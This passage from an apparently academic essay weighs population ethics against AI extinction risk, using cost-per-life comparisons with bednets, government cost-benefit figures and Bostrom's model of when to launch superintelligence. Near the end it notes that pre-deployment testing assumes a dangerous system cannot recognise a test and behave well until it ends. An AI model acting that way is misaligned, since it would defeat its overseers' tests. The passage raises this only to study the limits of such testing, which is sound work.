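Elections can produce the same kind of circle when one majority prefers the first candidate to the second, another the second to the third, and another the third to the first. Thomas therefore borrows a rule from voting theory that takes account of how strong the reasons are. The rule excludes an option if a chain of reasons leads from it to another option and every chain back contains a link weaker than any in the first chain. The reason to move from Even to Uneven has a strength of 30, while the way back goes through Small, and the reasons along it have a strength of only 5. The rule therefore excludes Even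 and permits Uneven and Small.

Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, argues that no theory of this general kind can avoid serious trouble. He considers theories on which an option is always permissible if nobody it creates has a bad life and nobody is worse off than they could have been, and he counts Thomas's published theories among them. (He sets aside choices between creating different people, so it doesn't matter whether a theory is narrow or wide.) His central example has three options, and the group of other people can be as large as we like:

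| Option | Ella | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Bleak | −9 | Never exist |
| Modest | 1 | 1 |
| Split | −10 | 1,000 |

If Bleak and Split are the only options, Bleak harms nobody, so we may choose it and have no duty to choose Split. It would be strange if adding Modest gave us that duty, since Split is even worse for Ella than Bleak. But Bleak looks wrong once Modest is available, because it creates only a miserable life when we could have created only good ones. Modest looks wrong too if the group is large enough, because each member loses 999. So either one of these judgements is mistaken or every option is wrong. Campbell thinks this casts doubt on the asymmetry, because he finds it unlikely that any other kind of theory could support it and avoid the problem.

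Under the voting rule, the wide, hard view permits only Split. The total view gives the same verdict, which is therefore not outlandish in itself. Oddly, though, we could permissibly have chosen Bleak over Split if Modest had not been available. This is a real drawback of the wide, hard view, but someone with a strong conviction that nobody has to create happy people could reasonably accept it. Necessitarianism has a similar drawback.

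### Does the asymmetry make extinction desirable?

Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the asymmetry favours extinction. He imagined people who would be equally happy whether they had children or let humanity end by having none. Among the billions of people who might follow, a few would surely be miserable. On the asymmetry, their misery is a reason not to create them, but everyone else's happiness is no reason to create anyone. The asymmetry therefore implies that it would be better to let humanity end.

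Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that this argument assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. People who accept the asymmetry already have reason to reject that assumption, because of Broome's result that neutral additions can cancel losses. Mogensen's version of that result includes a miserable life:

| Population | First person | Second person | Third person |
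|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed lives | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Mixed lives seems better than Modest lives, because the third person gains 4 and the second loses only 2. By neutrality, Alone is not better than Modest lives. If Alone were better than Mixed lives, it would also be better than Modest lives, so it can't be better than Mixed lives either, which means that adding a miserable person along with a happy one has not made the world worse.

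Mogensen finds the same mistake in Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar accepts that a life with some pleasure and no suffering would be no worse than never existing. But a life with welfare of 5 in one period and −1 in the next seems better than a life with 1 in both, so it can't be worse than never existing, even though it includes some suffering.

This is a good reply to the claim that a few bad lives are enough to make the future bad overall. But it assumes that one person's gain can outweigh another's loss, which is easy to accept when the loss is from 1 to −1. Someone who thinks that no number of pleasant lives can make up for one life of torture would not rank Mixed lives above Modest lives if the second person were being tortured, and the proof would then fail. The reply also doesn't help if most future lives would be bad. The asymmetry alone doesn't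 imply that extinction would be better, but it can when combined with a strong enough view about suffering.

The reply also makes it harder to say that extinction would be bad. Under neutrality, new lives can cancel gains as well as losses. In his later paper, Mogensen points out that happy future lives could therefore cancel whatever else makes survival valuable, such as the continuation of science or art. Someone who accepts the asymmetry might then have to say that, leaving aside the people it kills, extinction would be no worse than a long and happy future.

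Even someone who thinks an empty future would be better need not welcome an AI system that kills everyone, because the asymmetry is about creating people and doesn't weaken our reasons not to kill those who already exist. Negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimise suffering, has more difficulty ruling out such killing. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that it implies that it would be right to use a weapon that killed everyone painlessly, since each victim would have suffered at least a little if they had lived. Mogensen points out that, strictly, the objection works only if the weapon destroys every creature that can suffer, because animals would survive human extinction. Human extinction caused by AI could be even further from ending all suffering, because systems that replaced humans might create many more minds.

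### Why some people put vast suffering first

If we have no reason to create happy lives but strong reasons not to create miserable ones, the amount of misery in the far future may matter more than anything else about it. Alongside the better-known claims about extinction and humanity's long-run trajectory, Adamczewski (2017) lists Althaus and Gloor's claim that reducing risks of severe future suffering is overwhelmingly important.

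*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains why this concern leads to AI. An AI system more capable than humans could be better at preserving itself and its goals, so mistakes in those goals might last. The essay's AI forecasts are now old, but its argument doesn't depend on them. We can't confidently rule out enormous suffering in some AI futures, and the essay concludes that AI should be a priority both for people who focus on suffering and those who hope for the best possible future. According to Mogensen, one way the numbers could become so large is that digital minds may be easy to copy and capable of much better or worse lives than ours. He adds that some people will dismiss this as too speculative.

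Whether someone who accepts the asymmetry should put suffering first depends partly on how they answer the non-identity problem. On the narrow views, the miserable future was the only one of the three that present people had a duty to prevent. On the wide views, preventing the drab future was worth 450 billion units before costs, and preventing the miserable one was worth 600 billion. If the drab future were five times as likely as the miserable one, someone with a wide view should work on preventing the drab one first. Putting suffering first therefore follows most naturally from the asymmetry combined with either a narrow view or the belief that extreme suffering matters more than any amount of happiness.

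One might prevent a miserable future by making it happy or by ensuring that nobody lives in it. In the example, the two are worth the same on a narrow view, because each averts 100 billion units of misery, but on a wide view making the future happy is worth six times as much. Even on a narrow view, causing extinction would be a terrible method because of the people it would kill. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's advice to work directly against the causes of misery is sounder.

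The priority also depends on how likely these futures are. With one trillion possible victims at −10 each, the narrow views require the eight-billion-unit sacrifice only if the safeguard removes a risk greater than about one in 1,250. With 10¹⁶ possible victims, a risk of one in twelve million is enough. People who accept the asymmetry partly to avoid longtermist arguments from tiny probabilities of astronomical numbers of happy lives will therefore face the same kind of argument about lives of suffering.

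## The stakes of AI risk if only people alive today count

If only the eight billion people alive today count, one percentage point of extinction risk still amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If $10 billion of safety work removed that percentage point, each life saved would cost $125. The Against Malaria Foundation needs about $4,500 to save a child, or 36 times as much.

Many people who argue for AI safety like to start from a calculation like this because it lets them skip population ethics. Sceptics accept the arithmetic but doubt that $10 billion would reduce the risk by a whole percentage point. They also suspect that once others have paid for the cheap ways of reducing the risk, a donor who cares only about present people would do more good by funding bednets.

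### What the $125 assumes

The cost per life is the money spent, divided by eight billion times the fall in the probability of extinction. To conclude that AI safety beats bednets, one also has to assume that:

- the catastrophe kills everyone, and doesn't just leave them powerless;
- it comes while the people now alive are still alive;
- the work would not have happened anyway;
- the work does not increase the risk;
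- the death of an adult matters as much as the death of a child.

The estimate leaves plenty of room for error. At $4,500 a life, saving 80 million people with bednets would cost $360 billion, so AI work saves more lives per dollar in expectation if reducing the risk by one percentage point costs less than that. Even if the $10 billion had only a one-in-36 chance of achieving that reduction, and otherwise did nothing, it would match the bednets.

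That room shrinks quickly if the work might do harm, for example by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose it has a 51% chance of removing a percentage point of risk and a 49% chance of adding one. The expected reduction is then only 0.02 points, so each life saved costs $6,250, which is more than it costs to save a life with bednets.

Removing 1% of the risk is also easy to confuse with removing one percentage point. If the risk of extinction is 10%, removing 1% of it lowers the probability by only 0.1 percentage points. The table shows the cost per life saved for different levels of risk and different costs of removing 1% of it. Bednets save lives more cheaply wherever the figure is above $4,500.

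| Risk of extinction from AI | $1 billion removes 1% of it | $10 billion removes 1% of it | $100 billion removes 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $25 | $250 | $2,500 |
| 10% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |

Pessimism about AI matters more if only people alive today count than it does in Thorstad's model of the long future. For people alive today, the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk rises in proportion to the risk, whereas in Thorstad's model that value is the same however high the risk is.

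The sceptics' best argument is diminishing returns. Suppose the first percentage-point reduction in risk costs $10 billion and each further point costs three times as much as the one before.

| Percentage point removed | Cost | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| First | $10 billion | $125 |
| Second | $30 billion | $375 |
| Third | $90 billion | $1,125 |
| Fourth | $270 billion | $3,375 |
| Fifth | $810 billion | $10,125 |

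A donor should switch to bednets after the fourth point, even though the average cost over all five points, $3,025 per life, still looks better than bednets. Someone who judges the next donation by that average can therefore overestimate its value, even if the average is accurate for the field as a whole. If governments and AI companies will pay for the first four points anyway, a private donor is choosing between the fifth point and bednets.

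Two people can agree that only present lives count and that the risk is 10%, and still disagree about where to give, because they disagree about how much it would cost to reduce the risk further. Nobody has measured that cost, while the bednet estimate has much better evidence behind it. A donor who compares many guesses and picks the most promising one will also tend to pick one that is too optimistic. The calculation makes AI safety competitive with bednets, but AI safety is clearly better only under somewhat optimistic assumptions about cost.

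### Counting years instead of deaths

The malaria donation gives a child about 70 more years, at roughly $64 for each year of life. A catastrophe would kill people of all ages, who would lose fewer years on average. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, took a world population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. Sudden extinction would then cost each person 32.5 years and everyone together 247 billion. (This is a little low, because people who have already reached 38 will on average live past 70.5.)

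He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, spread evenly across the years, and estimated a cost of roughly $10,000 per year of life saved. That is far more than the best global health charities need to save a year of life, though it compares well with what rich countries pay for additional health care.

A donor who counts only people alive now should also exclude children born after the donation who will sleep under the nets it buys, which makes bednets look slightly less attractive.

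### What a government should pay

Governments already spend far more than $4,500 to save a life, so AI safety can meet their threshold for spending much more easily than a $4,500 one. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing.

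The argument uses the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. Agencies estimate what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death by asking them or by looking at wages for dangerous jobs and sales of products such as smoke alarms. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million per expected death prevented, and its range starts at about $7 million.

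The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least five billion people. Toby Ord estimated the risks over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together they come to 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.
2. A package of measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. It includes vaccine research, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety and governance.
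3. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each.
4. Agencies give less weight to later benefits. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is still more than the cost.

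About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only they count, with benefits of $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions very cautious. They think the package is more likely to lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. In that case, if each life were worth $11.8 million, the benefits at a 3% discount rate would be over 20 times the cost.

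They defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining an enormous set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This claim is plausible, but it is a judgement. On the cautious version that counts only Americans alive today, the package would fail the cost-benefit test if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points.

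A package that passes this test can still save fewer lives per dollar than bednets. If the package cuts the chance of losing five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves an expected five million lives worldwide at $80,000 each. If the cut is 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 each. Either cost is excellent by the standards of a government agency but poor by those of a global health charity. However, AI accounts for at most about $10 billion of the package, and that part could be much better value than the rest.

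Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, similarly finds for AI alone that spending at least 1% of national output a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he models, even with no value placed on future generations. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of national output every year, depending on how well the spending works. If it removed only a tenth of the 1% risk, the benefit would be $10,000 per person instead of $100,000. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

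### How much longtermism would add

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. One reason is that both would start with much the same measures, since AI safety and pandemic prevention save present lives cheaply and also protect the long-term future.

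The other reason is that safety measures have diminishing returns, partly because they make one another less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either probability alone reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If a government has already halved one, halving the other reduces the risk by only 0.25 points.

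The two governments would still differ on some projects, such as refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build these, because a refuge saves hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should also count what citizens will pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the long-term future, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year on such projects. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. This rose to 50% when respondents were prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better.

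Nuclear war would also rank higher for the cost-benefit government than for a longtermist. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential over the century at 0.1%, and the chance that AI does at 10%, so for a longtermist who uses his figures, the risk from AI is a hundred times as large. But if a full-scale war would kill five billion people, a 5% chance of one means 250 million expected deaths. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone means 800 million, about three times as many.

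They also argue that a government that accepted extreme costs for tiny reductions in existential risk might cut pensions, medical care and arts funding, and would soon lose voters' support. They therefore want longtermists to commit to asking governments only for policies that pass the cost-benefit test, with citizens' moral commitments included. Longtermists could reply that someone can think it especially bad for a generation to end humanity without thinking that preventing this justifies every sacrifice. Cost-benefit tests also rarely inspire voters, though they help civil servants choose between regulations.

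The claim that longtermism adds little is less convincing for AI than for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley expect a strongly longtermist government to slow down dangerous technologies, and they think voters would not accept losing the benefits. But slowing down might greatly reduce the risk from AI. They also compare the two policies by how much they reduce existential risk, which leaves out smaller declines in how well later generations live. Those declines would matter to longtermists but hardly at all to people alive today.

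### How soon the danger arrives

The $125 figure assumes that the catastrophe happens now. If it happens in fifty years, most of its victims will be people who are not alive today. Suppose that present people's ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80 and that everyone dies at 80. The last column of the table shows the most that reducing the risk by one percentage point could cost before bednets became the better choice, at $64 per year of life.

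| Years until the catastrophe | Present people still alive | Years of life they would lose | Most a percentage point could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 320 billion | $206 billion |
| 10 | 7 billion | 245 billion | $158 billion |
| 25 | 5.5 billion | 151 billion | $97 billion |
| 50 | 3 billion | 45 billion | $29 billion |
| 75 | 0.5 billion | 1.3 billion | $0.8 billion |

If one point of risk is spread evenly over the next hundred years, the limit is about $55 billion.

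If only people alive today count, the stakes depend heavily on when an AI catastrophe would happen. Someone who shares Häggström's fear of an AI apocalypse within seven years should expect it to kill more than 90% of the people now alive, while someone who thinks dangerous AI is a century away should expect it to kill almost none of them. For a longtermist, the date affects how much time there is to act but hardly changes what is at stake.

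Shulman and Thornley cite several forecasts that disagree about the date and size of the risk. Ord gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, and his 10% estimate of the risk covers a century. Joseph Carlsmith put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI above 10% before 2070. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance that by 2059 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Jones wrote in 2025 that many experts put the catastrophic risk over the next decade at 0.3% or more.

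The next table uses the same assumptions about ages and assumes that every catastrophe kills everyone, which is too pessimistic. It also assumes that the survey's catastrophe happens in 2059 and that the other risks are spread evenly over their periods.

| Forecast | Expected deaths among present people | Share of the risk that $10 billion must remove to match bednets at $4,500 a life |
|---|---|---|
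| Jones: 0.3% within a decade | 23 million | 10% |
| Survey: 5%, in 2059 | 235 million | 0.9% |
| Carlsmith: 10% before 2070 | 580 million | 0.4% |
| Ord: 10% within a century | 320 million | 0.7% |

Carlsmith and Ord give similar probabilities, but Carlsmith's forecast is nearly twice as bad for people alive today because the danger he describes comes sooner. The estimate of 0.3% within a decade looks the least alarming only because it is a minimum and leaves out any later risk.

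The forecasts by Ord, Carlsmith and the survey are now four to six years old, and AI had already begun to progress faster than predicted when those forecasts appeared. By June 2022, performance on two of four benchmarks was outside the range that forecasters had thought 90% likely ten months earlier. If dangerous AI arrives sooner, the case for reducing the risk for the sake of people alive today is stronger, but only up to a point, because research that takes fifteen years can't prevent a catastrophe in five.

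### If present people could live for thousands of years

All these figures are based on the assumption that nobody alive today will still be alive in a hundred years. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen question this, arguing that a small chance of extremely long lives could make the far future matter most even for someone who counts only present people. They say prudential longtermism holds for a person if our acts influence the expected value of that person's life mainly through their effects in the far future, which they define as starting a hundred years from now.

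Suppose medicine could stop ageing, and everyone kept the risk of death that Americans have at 30, which is 0.13% a year. They would live for about 770 years on average, and 27% would survive for a thousand. About 94 of the 770 years would fall within the next century and 676 after it. Without the treatment, a 30-year-old can expect about 50 more years. If q is the probability of getting the treatment, most of that person's expected years lie beyond the next century when

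676q > 94q + 50(1 − q),

which is true if q is above about 8%.

The 0.13% leaves out wars and other catastrophes. Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next century at one in six. If humanity also faced that chance of extinction every century, the average life would fall to about 320 years and the threshold would rise to about 25%. People who hope to live for centuries therefore have an extra reason to reduce extinction risk, but those who think it is high have less reason to expect such long lives.

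Gustafsson and Kosonen also defend a stronger version, on which a person's expected years after the next century outnumber those within it by 10,000 to one. Stopping ageing could produce that ratio only if the annual risk of death also fell below one in a million. They rely instead on uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and simulating it on a computer. Nobody knows whether the simulation would be conscious or whether the original person would survive as the simulation.

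Even if a simulated person lasted forever, their connection to the person who was scanned might fade. Suppose we should care about our future selves in proportion to how much of our psychology they keep, and that each year's self keeps 99% of the previous year's. To the person at the start, an endless life at constant welfare is then worth only 99 years of that welfare, with most of the value in the first century. For the stronger version to hold, each year's self would have to keep 99.9999%. On another view, an unbroken chain of psychological connections is enough, however much the person changes, so this discount doesn't apply.

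Many copies could make up for the fading. Suppose a scan could produce either one simulation that has four good years or two that have three good years each. Gustafsson and Kosonen think the pair is better for the person. Adding a second simulation with one good year to the four-year one would not make the person worse off, and three years each is better than four and one. If the benefits to copies add up, there is almost no limit to how much of the far future could belong to people alive today. If we should average them instead, the pair is worth only three years, and the strong version loses its main support.

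Gustafsson and Kosonen also discuss a more peculiar reason to doubt that you will live an extremely long life. If you were going to live for 80,000 years, it would be surprising to find yourself in the first 80. By this reasoning, someone who began by giving equal odds to a life of 80 years and a life of 80,000 should now give the longer one only about one chance in a thousand. They find that the usual replies to such arguments work less well here.

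Their case for the strong version also depends on multiplying small probabilities by enormous benefits, which few people do with their own lives. Hardly anyone would take a gamble that gave them a one-in-a-million chance of living ten million times as long and killed them immediately if they lost.

A practical objection is that almost all plans for a very long life can wait. A 30-year-old who might live to 1,000 will probably find out within seventy years whether the technology works, and could still do in 2090 almost anything they could do now for their welfare in 2700. Preparing too early could waste much of an ordinary lifetime. This is a good reason not to rearrange one's savings or career around the year 2700. But some choices can't wait, because they affect whether people live long enough to benefit from the technology. Someone might die in an AI catastrophe in 2040, or die of old age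 because the research came too late.

Longer lives may strengthen the case for AI safety over bednets less than one would expect, because they also raise the value of saving a child from malaria. Suppose everyone had a 10% chance of living for another 770 years. The average loss per person in a catastrophe would rise from 40 years to 113, while the gain from saving the child would rise from 70 years to 140, so the comparison would become only 1.4 times as favourable to AI safety.

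Distant aliens, if there are any, could be necessary people too. Nothing we do can reach a planet 10,000 light years away for at least 10,000 years, so whoever is living there when our influence arrives will exist whatever we choose now. If they live long enough to meet our descendants, a view that counts necessary people gives us a reason to care how those descendants treat them. This is very speculative, but it shows that restricting concern to necessary people excludes the far future only if certain facts hold.

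For AI policy, prudential longtermism differs from the usual kind mainly on speed. Gustafsson and Kosonen say their argument supports funding life-extension research and accepting greater existential risks from AI, because fast progress could bring longer lives in time for people alive today.

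## How long to delay superintelligence on each view

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, everyone who died during a delay would miss the chance of a far longer life. Longtermists would accept that delay for even a small gain in safety, because it would do very little harm to possible future people. Someone who counts only present people has to consider how many of them would still be alive when the delay ended.

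Bostrom saw this conflict in 2003, when he asked in the fourth section of *Astronomical Waste* what follows if we should mainly care about people who exist now or will come to exist. If none of them will live long enough to benefit from settling space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but not the only priority.

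But he also thought it overconfident to put the chance of radical life extension in our lifetimes below about 1%. If people alive today might experience billions of subjective years, they have an enormous stake in humanity surviving and an equally large one in living until the technology arrives. So he thought person-affecting utilitarians, unlike total utilitarians, must balance safety against speed.

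### Launching now or never

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, released in February 2026, quantifies that balance. Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a person who refuses to play is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will certainly die without one.

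His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and people live for 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching immediately increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

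which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The model therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the rest. Almost nobody would accept the second option. A defender can reply that letting a technology go ahead is different from killing most people by lottery, and that the lottery leaves a terrible inequality between the living and the dead. The simple model leaves out both differences. It also leaves out a longtermist's reason for preferring the second option to the first, which is that 240 million survivors could have descendants.

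### Choosing a date

The choice is not really between now and never, since safety research might lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model has four quantities:

- m0 = 1/40 is a person's yearly risk of death before the launch.
- m1 = 1/1400 is the yearly risk after a successful launch.
- p0 is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability, so that after t years it is p0·e^(−rt). A fall of 10% a year means that r is about 0.105.

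The expected number of years that a present person has left is then

(1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1.

The part before the plus sign is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance that they live to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Waiting makes success likelier but leaves fewer people alive to benefit. The best delay is

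(1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

or no delay at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. This amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, present people do best by launching once the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19%.

### The same choice for civilisation

Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, so the comparison below is a new calculation and not his. Suppose a longtermist wants to maximise the chance that civilisation survives, and that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry an assumed extinction risk h of 0.1% a year until a successful launch ends them. The chance of survival is then e^(−ht) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)), and the best delay is

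(1/r) × ln[p0(h + r)/h].

The table compares the two delays if safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year.

| Risk of launching today | Aim | Best delay | Risk at launch | Chance that civilisation survives | Years a present person can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Longest lives for present people | 0.7 years | 19% | 81% | 1,121 |
| 20% | Survival of civilisation | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% | 692 |
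| 50% | Longest lives for present people | 9 years | 19% | 81% | 910 |
| 50% | Survival of civilisation | 38 years | 0.9% | 95% | 565 |

If the initial risk is 20%, the longer wait raises civilisation's chance of survival by 15 percentage points but takes more than 400 years off the average life expectancy of people alive today, because about half of them would die before the launch. The two sides agree on the risks and the rate of safety progress, but their preferred delays differ by 28 years.

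The two formulas differ mainly in the danger of waiting, which is a 2.5% risk of death each year for a person and a 0.1% risk of extinction each year for civilisation. Under the rule from Binder's 2021 model of this trade-off, as Bostrom summarises it, the time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. In the example, by the time the risk from AI is down to 0.9%, the chance of a successful launch is growing by only 0.1% of itself each year, so further waiting would bring no net gain.

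The longtermist's answer depends heavily on h, the yearly background risk, which nobody knows well. If AI risk starts at 20%, the best delay is 51 years when h is 0.01% and 8 years when h is 1%. A longtermist who thinks the world is already very dangerous therefore has reason to hurry too.

Both answers also depend on how fast safety work lowers the risk. The next table again starts from a 20% risk and a background risk of 0.1% a year.

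| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay for present people | Risk they accept at launch | Best delay for civilisation | Risk it accepts at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 20% | 79 years | 9% |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 19% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% | 7.1 years | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% | 2.7 years | 0.04% |

Bostrom found the same pattern for present people. Moderate progress in safety work produces the longest delays, because they have little to gain by waiting if progress is slow and little need to wait long if it is fast. For civilisation, slower progress usually means a longer wait, because delay does it little harm. The delays the two views recommend differ by decades if safety work is slow but by only a year or two if it is very fast, so much of their practical disagreement would disappear if safety research went well.

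In Bostrom's summary, Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) considers a utilitarian planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same extinction risk every year, so the risk accumulates with use rather than all coming at launch. The best length of time depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, since people who are already rich should not risk their lives to become twice as rich. But if the AI can also reduce mortality, the planner should accept much more total risk, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra goods do. Jones's model therefore supports the view that longer lives, rather than greater wealth, are the main reason for present people to take large risks.

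### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three complications to the timing model. The table applies his formulas, assuming risk falls by 10% a year, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best delay at 20% initial risk | At 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic timing model | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| People discount later years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
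| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting in the basic model, because most of the 1,400 years are far away and count for little, while the years at risk in the near future count almost fully. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, a higher discount rate can lead people to launch earlier, because they want the improvement soon.

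A better life after the launch shortens the ideal delay only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people facing a 50% risk should still wait 3.6 years, because during those years their odds of surviving the launch improve faster than impatience and the chance of dying beforehand reduce the expected value of that life.

Bostrom models risk aversion by raising the total amount of good life to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Without discounting, a life of 1,400 years then counts for about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, which is consistent with his formula. But the formula also implies that someone with 40 years left should accept an even chance of immediate death if they would otherwise get slightly more than 102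 years. Many people would surely refuse this too. An estimate that works for ordinary medical choices may understate how cautious people are about a gamble of this size, and more caution would mean a longer delay.

### A short pause near the end

The calculations so far assume that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks progress would speed up sharply once an advanced system exists but before it is widely deployed, because researchers could study the system itself and use it to help with their work. He divides this period into a very productive phase lasting weeks or months, a fast phase of about a year, several years of slower progress, and a long phase in which little improves.

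Suppose the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for three months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The rates come from one of his scenarios, but the exact durations are assumptions. In the basic model without discounting, it's worth waiting only while the risk is above a limit that depends on the current rate of progress. For present people, the limit is 2% in the first phase, 8% in the second and 32% in the third. If the risk starts at 20%, they should wait through the first two phases, or 15 months, which brings it down to 11%. If it starts at 5%, they should wait only three months.

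On the same schedule, a longtermist who assumes a background risk of 0.1% a year and an initial risk of 20% should wait about 36 years. Longtermists and people with person-affecting views both favor the first 15 months of delay, which add the most safety per month, but they disagree about any delay beyond that.

The two views also differ on how fast to reach this stage. If the most productive research can happen only once the system exists, present people may gain from getting there sooner and then pausing. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the system would be ready in five years by default, and one of the best plans is to launch it after 1.3 years. A longtermist has much less reason to give up the slow safety progress made before the system exists, because waiting those extra years is so small a loss to civilisation.

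During a late pause, researchers can also find out how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's testing model, the risk at the start of the pause is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. It then drops to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. The best plan is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom says this approach helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. It also assumes that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

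### The old, the young and the worst off

People close to death have the most to lose from waiting. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone who can expect 60 more years should want a delay of about four years. Someone with eight years left should want to launch immediately, and should accept any risk up to 54%. Bostrom adds that poor or miserable people have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble.

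He argues that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, favours an earlier launch because the sick and the old gain most from an early date and can't wait for better odds. People in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

This result depends on what counts as being badly off. The old get extra weight if it means having few years left, but the young, who generally prefer to wait, get it if it means having lived few years so far. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, and the only dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a better claim to the drug just because he has lived for less time.

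Another possible view is that dying before about 70 is bad but living beyond it is not much better. Bostrom accepts that this would make the best delay significantly longer, because the old would have little to gain from a launch and children would have the most to lose. But he thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence could remove. Even today, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

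His argument measures how badly off people are by their prospects without superintelligence, but a prioritarian could instead look at how their lives actually turn out. If a launch fails, the worst-off people will be children who died at five, far younger than people who die of old age during a delay. Giving those children extra weight is a reason for caution, so prioritarianism does not clearly favour speed.

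### How long people would live and how soon they die

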